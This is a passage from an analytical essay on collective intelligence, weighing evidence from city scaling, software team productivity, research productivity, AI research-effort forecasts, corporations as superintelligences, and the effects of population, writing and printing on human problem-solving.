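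Even a reliable exponent of this kind doesn't show what happens when a city grows. Suppose a town of 100,000 people earns $30,000 per head and a city of a million earns $42,400. Comparing the two gives an exponent of 1.15. But the city may be richer because it has a port, or because ambitious people move there. If the town doubled its population, its people might still earn $30,000 each.

Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, show that this happens with real data. In the 19 cities they examined, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population as each city expanded, although some cities switched to a lower rate. Yet comparing the same cities at a single date gives an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7, which would suggest that cities become denser as they grow.

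The gap is even wider for wages. Across 363 US metropolitan areas in 2006, the exponent was 1.13, but when Marquis and Barthelemy followed each city from year to year, the average exponent was between 4 and 5. City size alone can hardly explain the higher figure. If a city's population grows by 1% a year while total wages grow by 5%, mostly because wages are rising across the whole country, the exponent is near 5.

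Neither figure isolates what people gain from having more neighbours, just as it was hard to separate a group's effect from its members' individual contributions when measuring the c factor. Cities therefore give some evidence that larger populations produce slightly more per head, but only weak evidence that size is the cause.

### Software teams

Open-source software, which anyone may read and help improve, has much more detailed records. Each change, called a commit, has an author and a date, so researchers can count who contributed what each week. They have still reached opposite conclusions about whether larger teams are more productive per member.

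Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window in a project's history, they compared the number of commits with the number of active developers. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers raised to a power of about 4/3, so twice as many active developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

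They suggested two explanations. Contributions may trigger each other, as when one person adds a feature with a bug and somebody else fixes it. Or a few people may do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The second explanation is the power-law case of keeping the best of a large population, and it doesn't require anyone to work better because of the others.

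Under the second explanation, the exponent follows from how unevenly contributions are spread. For the Apache web server, one of the projects, this gives an exponent of about 1.09, well below the measured 1.5. Uneven contributions therefore seem to account for only part of the effect there.

Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found the reverse in 2016. According to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), Scholtes's group studied 58 large projects and counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member. When the team doubled, output per head fell by between 15% and 45%, depending on whether they counted commits or characters changed and whether they divided by the week's active developers or by the whole team. They attributed the loss to coordination. They measured coordination by how often developers had to edit code that others had written, according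 to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019).

Maillart and Sornette replied that the two teams had studied different kinds of project. Most of the projects in the 2014 study had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen larger ones. If this explained the disagreement, each method should give the other team's result when applied to the other team's projects. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tried it:

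| Method | Projects from | Larger teams more productive per member | Larger teams less productive per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues | 147 | 1 |
| Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues | 55 | 3 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Sornette and colleagues | 29 | 130 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues | 0 | 58 |

The choice of method affected the results far more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a flaw in each study. Sornette and colleagues had apparently left out periods in which the relationship was not statistically significant, which removed many of the low exponents and raised the average. Scholtes and colleagues had included the first days of each project, when a founder often uploads months of earlier work at once, making a team of one or two look extremely productive. Correcting both flaws on all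 the projects narrowed the gap, but gains from size still appeared in about 85% of projects with Sornette's method and only 37% with Scholtes's.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how each method measures team size. Suppose a project has ten permanent members. In a quiet week, three of them make one commit each, and in the week before a release, nine of them make three each. Active developers have tripled and commits have risen from 3 to 27, which gives an exponent of 2, although nobody has joined. Counting everyone from the past 295 days errs the other way, because someone who fixed a typo in March still counts as a full member in November.

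*Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), by Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues including Scholtes, took a more careful sample of 201 projects across ten bands of team size and again found that members of larger teams produced less. But according to Gut and Goldman, the same study found slight gains from size in teams of fewer than 20. That partly fits the 2014 results, in which the exponent fell to about 1 or less above 30 to 50 active developers. Most likely, very small teams benefit from new members and large ones do not.

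Gut and Goldman also describe a way to measure a team's effective size by how evenly its members share the work. Ten people who contribute equally have an effective team size of ten, but if one person does 91% of the work and the others do 1% each, it is about 1.7. A study of small projects used this measure and found that productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and the rest helped occasionally. A project with a thousand contributors may be much closer to a small team with many helpers than to a collective mind of a thousand people.

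All these studies measure activity rather than problem-solving. A commit may correct a spelling mistake or fix a security hole that threatened millions of users. The results can also depend on the software that extracts the records. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three studies of software development with four extraction tools, and the choice of tool changed the conclusion of one study.

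### Small teams that disrupt and large teams that develop

A research team's size may affect what kind of work it produces as well as how much. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They scored each by how later authors cited it:

disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

For a scientific paper, *i* is the number of later papers that cite it without citing any of its references, *j* is the number that cite both, and *k* is the number that cite only the references. A paper with *i* = 60, *j* = 20 and *k* = 20 scores 0.4, which suggests that it has replaced what came before. A paper with *i* = 10, *j* = 70 and *k* = 20 scores −0.6, because most later papers treat it as an addition to older work.

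Smaller teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. Citations are an imperfect measure of disruption, since authors often cite whatever is customary in their field. But if the finding is right, no single exponent can describe how research ability grows with team size. An organisation that merged its small teams into large ones might develop its ideas faster but have fewer new ones.

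### More researchers for the same progress

For whole research fields, the most influential study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). It divides progress into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective researchers

Bloom and colleagues count a field's effective researchers by dividing its research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, because counting job titles would miss differences in pay and equipment. A laboratory that spends $50 million a year when such workers earn $100,000 has 500 effective researchers, even if it employs only 200 people and spends the rest of the money on machines.

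Computer chips are the clearest case that Bloom and colleagues studied. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that rate came to require more than 18 times as many effective researchers, so research productivity in this sense fell by the same factor. They also found large declines in fields such as crop yields and medicine. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), which summarises the findings, the number of effective researchers in the economy as a whole has grown about twentyfold since 1930, while technological progress has continued at roughly the same rate.

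The usual explanation is that people find the easy ideas first, which economists call fishing out. Another is that when more people work at once, more of them duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a hundred times as many researchers would make only about thirty times as much progress in a year. They cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute around half of this apparent crowding to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded, because the most able people were already in it.

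Research may also have become worse organised, with more time going to grant applications and more caution about unusual projects. This would be a civilisation-scale process loss. It can't be distinguished from fishing out using records of total spending and total progress, because both raise the spending needed for the same progress.

The apparent fall in research productivity may result from how progress is measured. For chips, Bloom and colleagues count each doubling as the same amount of progress, so going from one million transistors to two million counts as much as going from one billion to two billion. If one counts the transistors added instead, forty years of doubling every two years multiplies the yearly gain by about a million. With 18 times as many researchers, the gain per researcher would be about 58,000 times as large, rather than one eighteenth as large. Neither scale is obviously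 right. Doublings are closer to how economists measure growth, but they don't show how much a chip can do that it couldn't do before.

A field's collective ability can rise while its output per researcher falls. Suppose a field used to solve ten problems a year with 100 researchers and now solves ten with 2,000. Output per researcher has fallen by 95%. But if today's problems are thirty times as hard, the field does thirty times as much work, and each researcher does one and a half times as much as before. By Ngo's (*t*, *n*) measure, the modern field could outperform the old one at nearly everything, even though it solves fewer problems per researcher.

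The figure of thirty is the weak point in this argument. If the only evidence that problems have become harder is that they take more researchers, the argument is circular, because a field would also need more researchers if they had become worse. Testing today's scientists on the problems of 1930 doesn't help, since they learned the answers at university. Better evidence would be a set of unsolved problems that stayed the same while the field changed, such as open conjectures in mathematics, although the easiest of these get solved first.

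### Research effort as a common unit

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure human and AI research effort on a single scale, the number of human researchers. They define AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. Unlike IQ and the c factor, this unit has a true zero, so it allows ratios, and it refers directly to a group of people.

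Their main claim is that AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which rises by at most 4% a year. From the trends of early 2025, they estimated that better training and algorithms could let developers run ten times as many copies of a model at a given level of ability each year, and that buying more hardware could multiply the number by another 2.5. Together these give a factor of 25 a year, or growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate. They also describe a conservative scenario in which AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after parity, which would still multiply it by about ten million over a decade.

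They then ask how much extra effort would produce a century of technological progress in ten years. Their model is

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ represents duplication, and they set it at 0.75. Here β represents fishing out, not the scaling exponent used for cities, and they set it at 2.4.

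For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort must first rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. New ideas then become harder to find ten times as fast, so effort must also grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. Over ten years, that growth adds another factor of 29. The combined increase is a little over 600-fold, far below the ten million of the conservative scenario.

The calculation depends largely on how well thought can replace the other things research needs. A drug trial, for example, takes years no matter how many minds design it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could plan experiments much better, use simulations, and make up for slow fields with rapid progress in others, such as mathematics and computer science. But in a footnote they consider a model in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because the work that people can do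 in parallel runs out. In that model, even if ideas don't get harder to find, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast. In the main model, the same increase would at first make it almost 180,000 times as fast. They concede that under the logarithmic model the case for a century of progress in a decade no longer seems clear.

There is no evidence from groups of that size to choose between these models. Λ comes from human research, in which the number of researchers grew perhaps twentyfold over most of a century, and the scenario applies it to ten-million-fold growth in a decade. AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work more than people do if they are copies of one model. But MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out gains from making the AI smarter instead of more numerous, which could be far larger than the gains from extra copies.

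Research effort is also a poor unit for measuring single tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to match what the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 150 million researchers, about fifteen times as many as there are in the world. AlphaFold did not multiply the world's scientific progress by fifteen, because nobody would have paid people to work out most of those structures, and its predictions leave out much of what an experiment reveals. Research effort is a useful unit only for research as a whole, and nobody has yet found a direct way to measure it at that scale.

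### Whether firms and states are already superintelligent

The computer scientist Danny Hillis argues in *The First Machine Intelligences* (2019) that corporations and nation states are superintelligences people have already built. He calls them hybrids because they consist of people and information technology. They can do things no individual can, and they develop goals of their own that don't always match their creators' interests.

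The best evidence for his view is the breadth of large organisations. An aircraft manufacturer employs experts in metallurgy, software, tax law and pilot fatigue, and can use all of them on the same day. Even an extraordinarily intelligent person could not match that range. A commenter on *SRG 4* argues that someone far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could perhaps master any one field better than its current experts, but would never have the time or memory to master them all.

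Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, agrees in *Corporations vs. Superintelligences* that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he argues that firms are superhuman only at work that divides well among many people. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have let its best player choose the moves, but it would probably not have played much better than that player and would have lost to the world champion.

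Scott Alexander similarly argues in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015) that no number of ordinary eight-year-olds could form a team that beats a chess grandmaster. The crowd's draw against Carlsen in 2025 shows that a crowd can do better at chess than he and Yudkowsky might lead one to expect, but it was one slow game, and the crowd had expert coaches.

States and firms are also slow. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government had about two weeks to decide how to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy's later judgement that it would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to choose within 24 hours. They also mention that US regulators held a key meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the rules require at least 15 days' notice. These delays happen because people in an organisation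 have to wait for each other, however clever they are, and as Amdahl's law implies, hiring more people doesn't shorten the wait.

Whether organisations count as superintelligent therefore depends on how strict the definition is. Given a year, a large firm greatly outperforms the best individuals in engineering, logistics and applied research, so Hillis has a reasonable case under Bostrom's general definition. No existing firm or state meets the stricter requirement of superiority on virtually all tasks, because none can reliably beat the best individual at chess, writing a novel, or finding a proof that depends on one idea. None meets Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence either, because it would have to vastly outperform all the others.

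Yudkowsky and Alexander are right that an organisation's advantage over its members is enormous on some tasks and close to zero on others, while a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would have an advantage on nearly every task that consists of thinking, including those that can't be divided. Calling both superintelligent would hide this difference, which matters most when comparing organisations with machines.

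The reading group's discussion of Walmart and South Korea was instead about whether organisations could improve themselves explosively. One member suggested that a firm might find a drug that makes its staff cleverer, or a much better way to share information and filter out bad ideas. The firm would pull far ahead only if its rivals could not copy the discovery. Katja Grace answered that an organisation might become much more intelligent even if the others kept pace, and that she had meant to ask about this possibility. If every firm improved at once, none would gain a lead, but humanity's collective intelligence would still rise.

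Commenters on *SRG 4* disagreed about how superintelligent organisations could become. One thought they probably couldn't become much more superintelligent than they already are. Another replied that a team of people with steadily better AI has no upper limit, but someone objected that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The last two views could both be right at different times. It makes sense to credit the whole organisation while people still improve an AI system's results, but once they add almost nothing, the organisation's intelligence is just that of its AI.

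## Historical evidence on population, writing and printing

There is no other group to compare humanity with, so evidence that its collective intelligence has risen must come from its own past. Researchers use data on population, tools, books and city sizes, and look for cases in which one possible cause changed while the others stayed much the same.

### More people, more inventors

The simplest possible cause is the number of people. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. His model therefore says

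growth rate of technology = g × p

where *p* is the population and *g* is research productivity per person. Kremer combines this with Thomas Malthus's idea that population rises until it reaches the limit that technology can support. Better farming then feeds more people instead of making each person richer, which gives

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − α)

Here α, between 0 and 1, describes how strongly output responds to extra workers on the same land. A population twice as large should grow at twice the percentage rate, so growth should be faster than exponential.

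Estimates of world population fit this fairly well. The population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. Growth reached about 2% a year in the 1960s and then slowed. Kremer attributes the slowdown to rising incomes.

But Kremer infers technology from population rather than measuring it, so anything else that made population growth accelerate would fit the figures just as well. He found that the calendar year explains almost none of the pattern, but he concedes that a variable that grew exponentially at the right rate could explain it instead of population. The world also has only one history, so there is nothing to compare it with.

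### Regions that the sea separated

To compare several separate histories, Kremer went back to the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas, flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If all four started with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more potential inventors and should have had more advanced technology by about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

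| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set *g*) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked some of the mainland's tools. If size made no difference, the chance of four regions falling into this order would be one in 24. Kremer adds a fifth case, tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania, whose inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. That lowers the chance to one in 120.

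Land area is a good choice because technology doesn't change it. Comparing populations alone can't show whether a large population led to better farming or resulted from it. Comparing modern countries wouldn't help either, since ideas cross borders. Kremer notes that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technologies invented by at least as many people.

The odds of one in 24 are weaker evidence than they seem. Kremer judged the levels of technology by eye, and the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia, for instance, had more large animals that people could domesticate. His model also predicts a population density for the Americas that is less than a sixth of the estimated one. Tasmania's place in the ranking is in doubt because it may have been more densely populated than Australia, though Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert. Without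 Tasmania, three inhabited regions remain, and they would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

### How a small population could lose a skill

Tasmania has become the most disputed case in this literature. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that isolation slowed invention there and also caused people to lose skills their ancestors had. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, an archaeological site in Tasmania, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared from the record by about 3,500 years ago.

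In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most end up worse than their model, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Let *L* be the amount by which the average learner falls short, *S* the spread of results among learners, and *N* the number of learners. For the bell-like curve that Henrich uses, the best learner in the new generation should differ from the best in the old one by

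change in the best skill = S × ln N − L

where ln is the natural logarithm. The population keeps the skill only if *N* is at least e^(L/S). Suppose that for a simple skill *L* is three times *S*, and for a complex one it is eight times *S*. The simple skill then needs only about 20 learners, but the complex one needs about 3,000. If rising seas cut a population of 4,000 learners down to 1,000, it keeps the simple skill and gradually gets worse at the complex one.

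This explains how people could lose a technique without becoming less intelligent. It also resembles the case of MegaEarth's cleverest inhabitant, because the best result in a group rises only slowly with the group's size.

### What the Tasmanians lost

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its account of Tasmania. They say bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person broke a long bone and rubbed the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to produce. If the population had become too small to maintain complex skills, it should have lost canoes before bone points.

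Henrich's list of losses is much longer, including fish hooks, nets and boomerangs, but he says that Tasmanians had probably lost these "or never developed" them. For example, fish bones disappear from the Tasmanian record by about 3,800 years ago, which suggests that people gave up fishing. A rival interpretation is that they never fished and the bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered, but this doesn't explain why seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. Henrich answers that his argument doesn't depend on whether Tasmanians ever fished, because it would be just as puzzling if an island people had never learned to fish.

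The difference does matter for choosing between explanations, because only a loss supports the idea that small populations fail to copy complex skills. If Tasmanians never had boomerangs, Kremer's simpler account, that fewer people make fewer inventions, is enough.

The other part of the dispute is about whom people copy. Henrich assumed that everyone copies the most skilled person, but studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations by Vaesen, population size had no effect on skill when learners copied only a parent or followed the majority, and it mattered only within a certain range when they copied at random. Henrich had called his assumption cautious because if skills decline even when everyone copies the best model, they must also decline when people choose badly. That may be true, but his explanation requires the decline to depend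 on population size, and it doesn't when people copy a parent or the majority. Vaesen and colleagues add that people who are losing a skill could spend more time practising it.

Defenders of the population account replied that their critics had ignored evidence from languages and modern innovation. *Reply to Henrich et al* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) dismissed the "Tasmanian effect" as a red herring. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about Tasmania itself, because the one loss that both sides accept is of such a simple object.

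Powell and colleagues argued in 2009 that the more varied tools, art and ornaments of the Upper Palaeolithic, a period of the Stone Age, appeared in each region when its population became dense enough. Vaesen and colleagues point to newer genetic estimates in which the change came to Africa while populations were shrinking and to Europe when the population was unusually small. Population estimates from genes are too uncertain to settle the question.

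### Counting tools

Living societies and those that outsiders described in detail give better data than archaeological sites. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd (2010), compared ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. Kline and Boyd listed every tool for getting food from the sea and counted its working parts. In the science writer Matt Ridley's examples, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and the tools had more parts on average. Malekula had the fewest kinds, with 13, and Hawaii, which had about 275,000 people, had the most, with 71.

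Ten groups is a small sample, and research elsewhere has given mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, tested 40 farming and herding groups and compared the result with two earlier studies:

| Groups | Tools counted | What predicted larger or more complex toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania | Tools for getting food from the sea | Population |
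| 40 farming and herding groups on several continents | All tools for getting food | Population |
| 20 hunter-gatherer groups on several continents | All tools for getting food | Risk that food runs short |

Among the 40 farming and herding groups, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts, with all quantities on logarithmic scales. These links remained after Collard and colleagues controlled for rainfall and temperature, which they used as indicators of how risky the food supply was.

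Hunter-gatherers' toolkits elsewhere also seem to depend more on risk than on population. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of North American groups which found richer toolkits in riskier environments, perhaps because a specialised tool helps when a missed catch means going hungry. Fogarty (2017) notes that, across the field, theoretical models often explain the growth of culture by population, while statistical studies often find that the environment matters more.

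Kline and Boyd object that the earlier studies of mainland groups did not count contact with neighbours. A band of 200 people who regularly meet ten other bands can learn from far more than 200 people. But Collard and colleagues' farmers and herders also had neighbours, and their own populations predicted their toolkits without a correction for contact. Collard and colleagues suggest other explanations, that hunter-gatherers may share information more freely, which would make up for their small numbers, or that population may matter only above some size, since the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier sample had about 12,000 people and many of the farming groups were much larger.

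In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one other explanation, and two of the eight supported population. Both of those studied groups that farmed, so the pattern may be real but limited to such groups. Mark Collard co-wrote one of the two supporting studies as well as the Vaesen critique.

Causation may also run from tools to population. People with better farming tools can feed more children, as Kremer's model assumes, so farmers would have both large toolkits and large populations even if population size had no effect on invention. Vaesen and colleagues point out another possibility, that large societies have specialists. A full-time blacksmith makes more complex things than someone who also has to farm, hunt and build. In that case, a large population helps by letting people divide the work rather than by giving learners a better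 master to copy.

Experiments can show the direction of causation, but their results also conflict. In the computer game by Derex and colleagues, larger groups were better at preserving a complex design. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing planes made by one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distance improved over the generations only when people saw the planes of one earlier participant. Seeing planes by several participants may have overloaded people's memory and made them copy less selectively.

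### The collective brain

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) gives a more general account, in which population is only one of several causes. It compares a society to a brain, with people as its neurons. No single person needs to understand the whole, just as no neuron contains a thought. The paper argues that most inventions come from accidents, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas.

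Three things then determine how quickly a society innovates: sociality (how many people there are and how well they are connected), fidelity (how accurately they pass on what they know) and variety (the extent to which they try different things). In the formula for the best learner, sociality raises *N*, fidelity lowers *L* and variety raises *S*.

The formula suggests that copying fidelity can matter far more than population size. The complex skill in the example above needed about 3,000 learners. If people halved the average loss in copying, it would need only about 55, the square root of 3,000. In this model, halving the loss does as much as squaring the population. An invention that improves copying could change what a society can do even if its population stayed the same.

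Muthukrishna and Henrich support their account with cases of several people making the same discovery. At least 22 inventors made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and travelling among islands. Such cases suggest that somebody will combine the necessary ideas once they are in circulation, but they also show people duplicating each other's work. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on examples and that nobody has checked a random sample of inventions.

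Larger cities tend to produce more patents per head, though this depends on how researchers draw a city's boundaries. Better evidence comes from American counties between 1880 and 1940. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) reports that Winkler and colleagues used the range of surnames in a county to estimate how varied its people's backgrounds were. More varied counties produced more patents per head, and people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in a more varied county. To get better evidence of cause, they also used differences in immigration that arose from accidents, such as famines abroad and which towns happened to get a railway. This makes it much harder to explain the link between variety and patents by wealthy counties attracting inventive people, although patents are still only a sign of problem-solving.

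More connection doesn't always help, because in a well-connected population one good solution can spread so quickly that nobody develops a rival that would have been better in the long run. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range after 1908, and they largely vanished from American roads for a century. A market less connected to Ford's might have kept improving them.

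Language may have improved in the same way as tools. As Polynesian populations grew, their languages became more likely to gain words and less likely to lose them. The average American knows roughly ten times as many words as the average member of a small-scale society. A larger vocabulary makes some ideas easier to pass on, so population growth can also raise the fidelity of transmission. Muthukrishna and Henrich name spoken language, writing and printing as successive improvements in fidelity.

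### What writing changes

Writing stores information outside anyone's memory, so a group can keep more than its members remember. An official who remembers a few dozen debts can record thousands, and a successor can collect them after the official dies. A letter carries the same words across a country even if the messenger doesn't understand them.

Writing also helps stop small errors from building up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on a story unchanged by word of mouth, the story has only a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations intact. Scribes make mistakes too, but a reader who has an older copy can find and correct them.

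Writing helps even more with long arguments, and this may be its largest contribution to collective problem-solving. A listener who remembers each step of a 200-step proof with 99% reliability has about a 13% chance of remembering all of them. A reader can reread any step as often as necessary, and someone who never met the author can check the proof a century later.

The anthropologist Jack Goody made the best-known case for such effects, first with the literary historian Ian Watt in the 1960s. He argued that people notice contradictions more easily when two statements are side by side on a page, and that lists and tables encourage them to sort things into explicit categories, which speakers rarely do. He and Watt connected the spread of alphabetic writing in ancient Greece with the rise of formal logic and of history as distinct from myth.

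Critics answered that Goody credited writing with effects that had other causes. Indian priests passed on the Vedas, a very large body of religious texts, by memory for many centuries, using elaborate recitation methods to prevent errors. People can therefore transmit texts accurately without writing, though doing so takes years of training.

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested whether literacy improves reasoning among the Vai people of Liberia, who have a script of their own that they learn outside school. This let them separate literacy from schooling, which usually come together. People who could read only the Vai script showed no general advantage in reasoning. They did better at tasks that resembled the ways they used writing, while schooling had broader effects.

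Scribner and Cole's results are strong evidence against the idea that reading makes each person a better reasoner. They are much weaker evidence about groups, because testing people one at a time misses most of the effects of writing. A farmer who can't read still benefits when an engineer calculates the strength of a bridge on paper. Writing could therefore raise the collective baseline without changing the individual human baseline.

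### States with and without writing

Researchers need comparable records of many societies to look for effects on whole societies. The Seshat database codes features of past societies, such as their population, territory, levels of administration, money and kinds of written text. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), Shin and colleagues used Seshat to examine hundreds of societies over thousands of years.

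Researchers found that societies first developed mainly by growing in population and territory. Beyond a certain size, which they call the scale threshold, most further change was in information processing and economic systems. Societies that passed a second point, the information threshold, could then resume growing. One interpretation is that a state can grow only so large before officials lose track of its taxes, laws and people, and that better records remove this limit.

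The order of events suggests that records caused the later growth but doesn't establish it, because prosperity might have led a state both to expand and to hire scribes. Using the pattern as evidence about writing is also somewhat circular, since Seshat's measure of information processing already includes writing. The thresholds describe how states developed, not a level of intelligence at which they became able to solve new problems.

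Missing evidence is another difficulty. In 2021, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues withdrew a different Seshat paper, about whether belief in moralising gods came before or after large societies. Critics had shown that the result depended on treating missing information as evidence that such beliefs were absent. The withdrawal doesn't show that Shin and colleagues were wrong, but the same mistake is a serious risk in any history of writing, because societies without writing leave fewer records and coders know less about what else they had.

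The Inca empire governed millions of people across the Andes without writing in the usual sense. It had roads, storehouses and a system of labour taxes, and its officials kept accounts on khipus, knotted cords on which the type and position of a knot represent a number in base ten. Trained specialists made and read them. Scholars still disagree about whether some khipus also recorded names or stories.

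The Inca case suggests that administration requires durable records, which need not be texts, but writing may still have other advantages. A khipu could preserve a count of llamas or labourers, but nobody has shown that one could preserve a long argument for a stranger to check. Administration is easier to see in a database than argument is, so studies of state size may miss the uses of writing that matter most to science.

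### Printing and the growth of books and cities

Printing made copies of texts cheap. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Muthukrishna and Henrich say that he made some improvements, but that his real contribution was to popularise existing techniques.

Knowledge is more likely to survive when copies are cheap enough to make in large numbers. If each copy of a book has a 1% chance of lasting 500 years, a work with five handwritten copies has about a 5% chance of surviving, while one with 500 printed copies has a chance of over 99%. Printed copies are also nearly identical, so readers in different cities can discuss the same page or diagram. But a mistake in the type is also repeated in every copy.

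Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated in 2009 how many books Europeans produced from the sixth to the eighteenth century. For manuscripts, they started from the number that survive and allowed for losses. For printed books, they multiplied the number of known editions by an estimated number of copies per edition. In their estimates, manuscript production rose strongly in the later Middle Ages, well before Gutenberg, and book production then grew far beyond what scribes had produced.

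Estimates of how many manuscripts medieval scribes produced depend heavily on the assumed losses. Assuming that one manuscript in 50 survived, rather than one in 100, halves the estimate. That uncertainty is too small to hide the effect of printing on the number of books, but it makes it harder to say how fast production was growing before the press. The earlier growth suggests that rising demand for books helped bring about the press.

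Demand is also the main obstacle to measuring printing's effect on the economy, because printers wanted customers and so presumably preferred cities with good prospects. In 2011, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar addressed this problem by using cities' distance from Mainz. Early printers learned a complicated trade from Gutenberg's circle there and tended to spread it outwards, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects.

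To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose 60% of cities near Mainz and 20% of distant ones had a press by 1500, and the near cities grew by 8 percentage points more over the next century. If distance affected growth only through printing, the 40-point difference in the share of cities with a press produced the 8 points of extra growth. The effect of a press on a city that got one would be 8/0.4, or 20 percentage points of growth.

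Dittmar found that cities with early presses had grown no faster than similar cities before printing arrived, but grew substantially faster in the sixteenth century. This is good evidence that printers did not simply choose cities that were already booming. The method still assumes that nothing other than printing favoured the area around Mainz after 1500. Mainz lies on the Rhine, a major trade route, and a later change in trade could also have helped nearby cities. Comparing growth rates before 1450 can't rule that out.

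The number of printers mattered as well as their presence. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied competition between printers, using printers' deaths to identify changes in competition unrelated to local demand. Firms facing more competition did more to spread new ideas, including those of the Protestant Reformation. The effect of a press depends partly on who controls it, because a printer with no rivals can keep prices high or refuse a controversial book, while an author turned away by one of several printers can go to another.

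East Asia is a useful comparison because printing was much older there. Chinese printers were producing whole books from carved wooden blocks by the ninth century, and Bi Sheng made movable type from clay in the eleventh. Koreans were printing with metal type before Gutenberg. But woodblocks remained the usual method in China until the nineteenth century, and printing spread there gradually over many centuries.

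Woodblocks were often the sensible choice, because a Chinese printer using movable type needed thousands of different characters, while a European needed only a small set of letters. A publisher could also store carved blocks and print a few more copies when needed. Governments and Buddhist monasteries sponsored much of the early printing, and large commercial markets for books developed later. Printing is therefore unlikely to have a fixed effect on a society, since costs, scripts and markets affected how people used it in East Asia.

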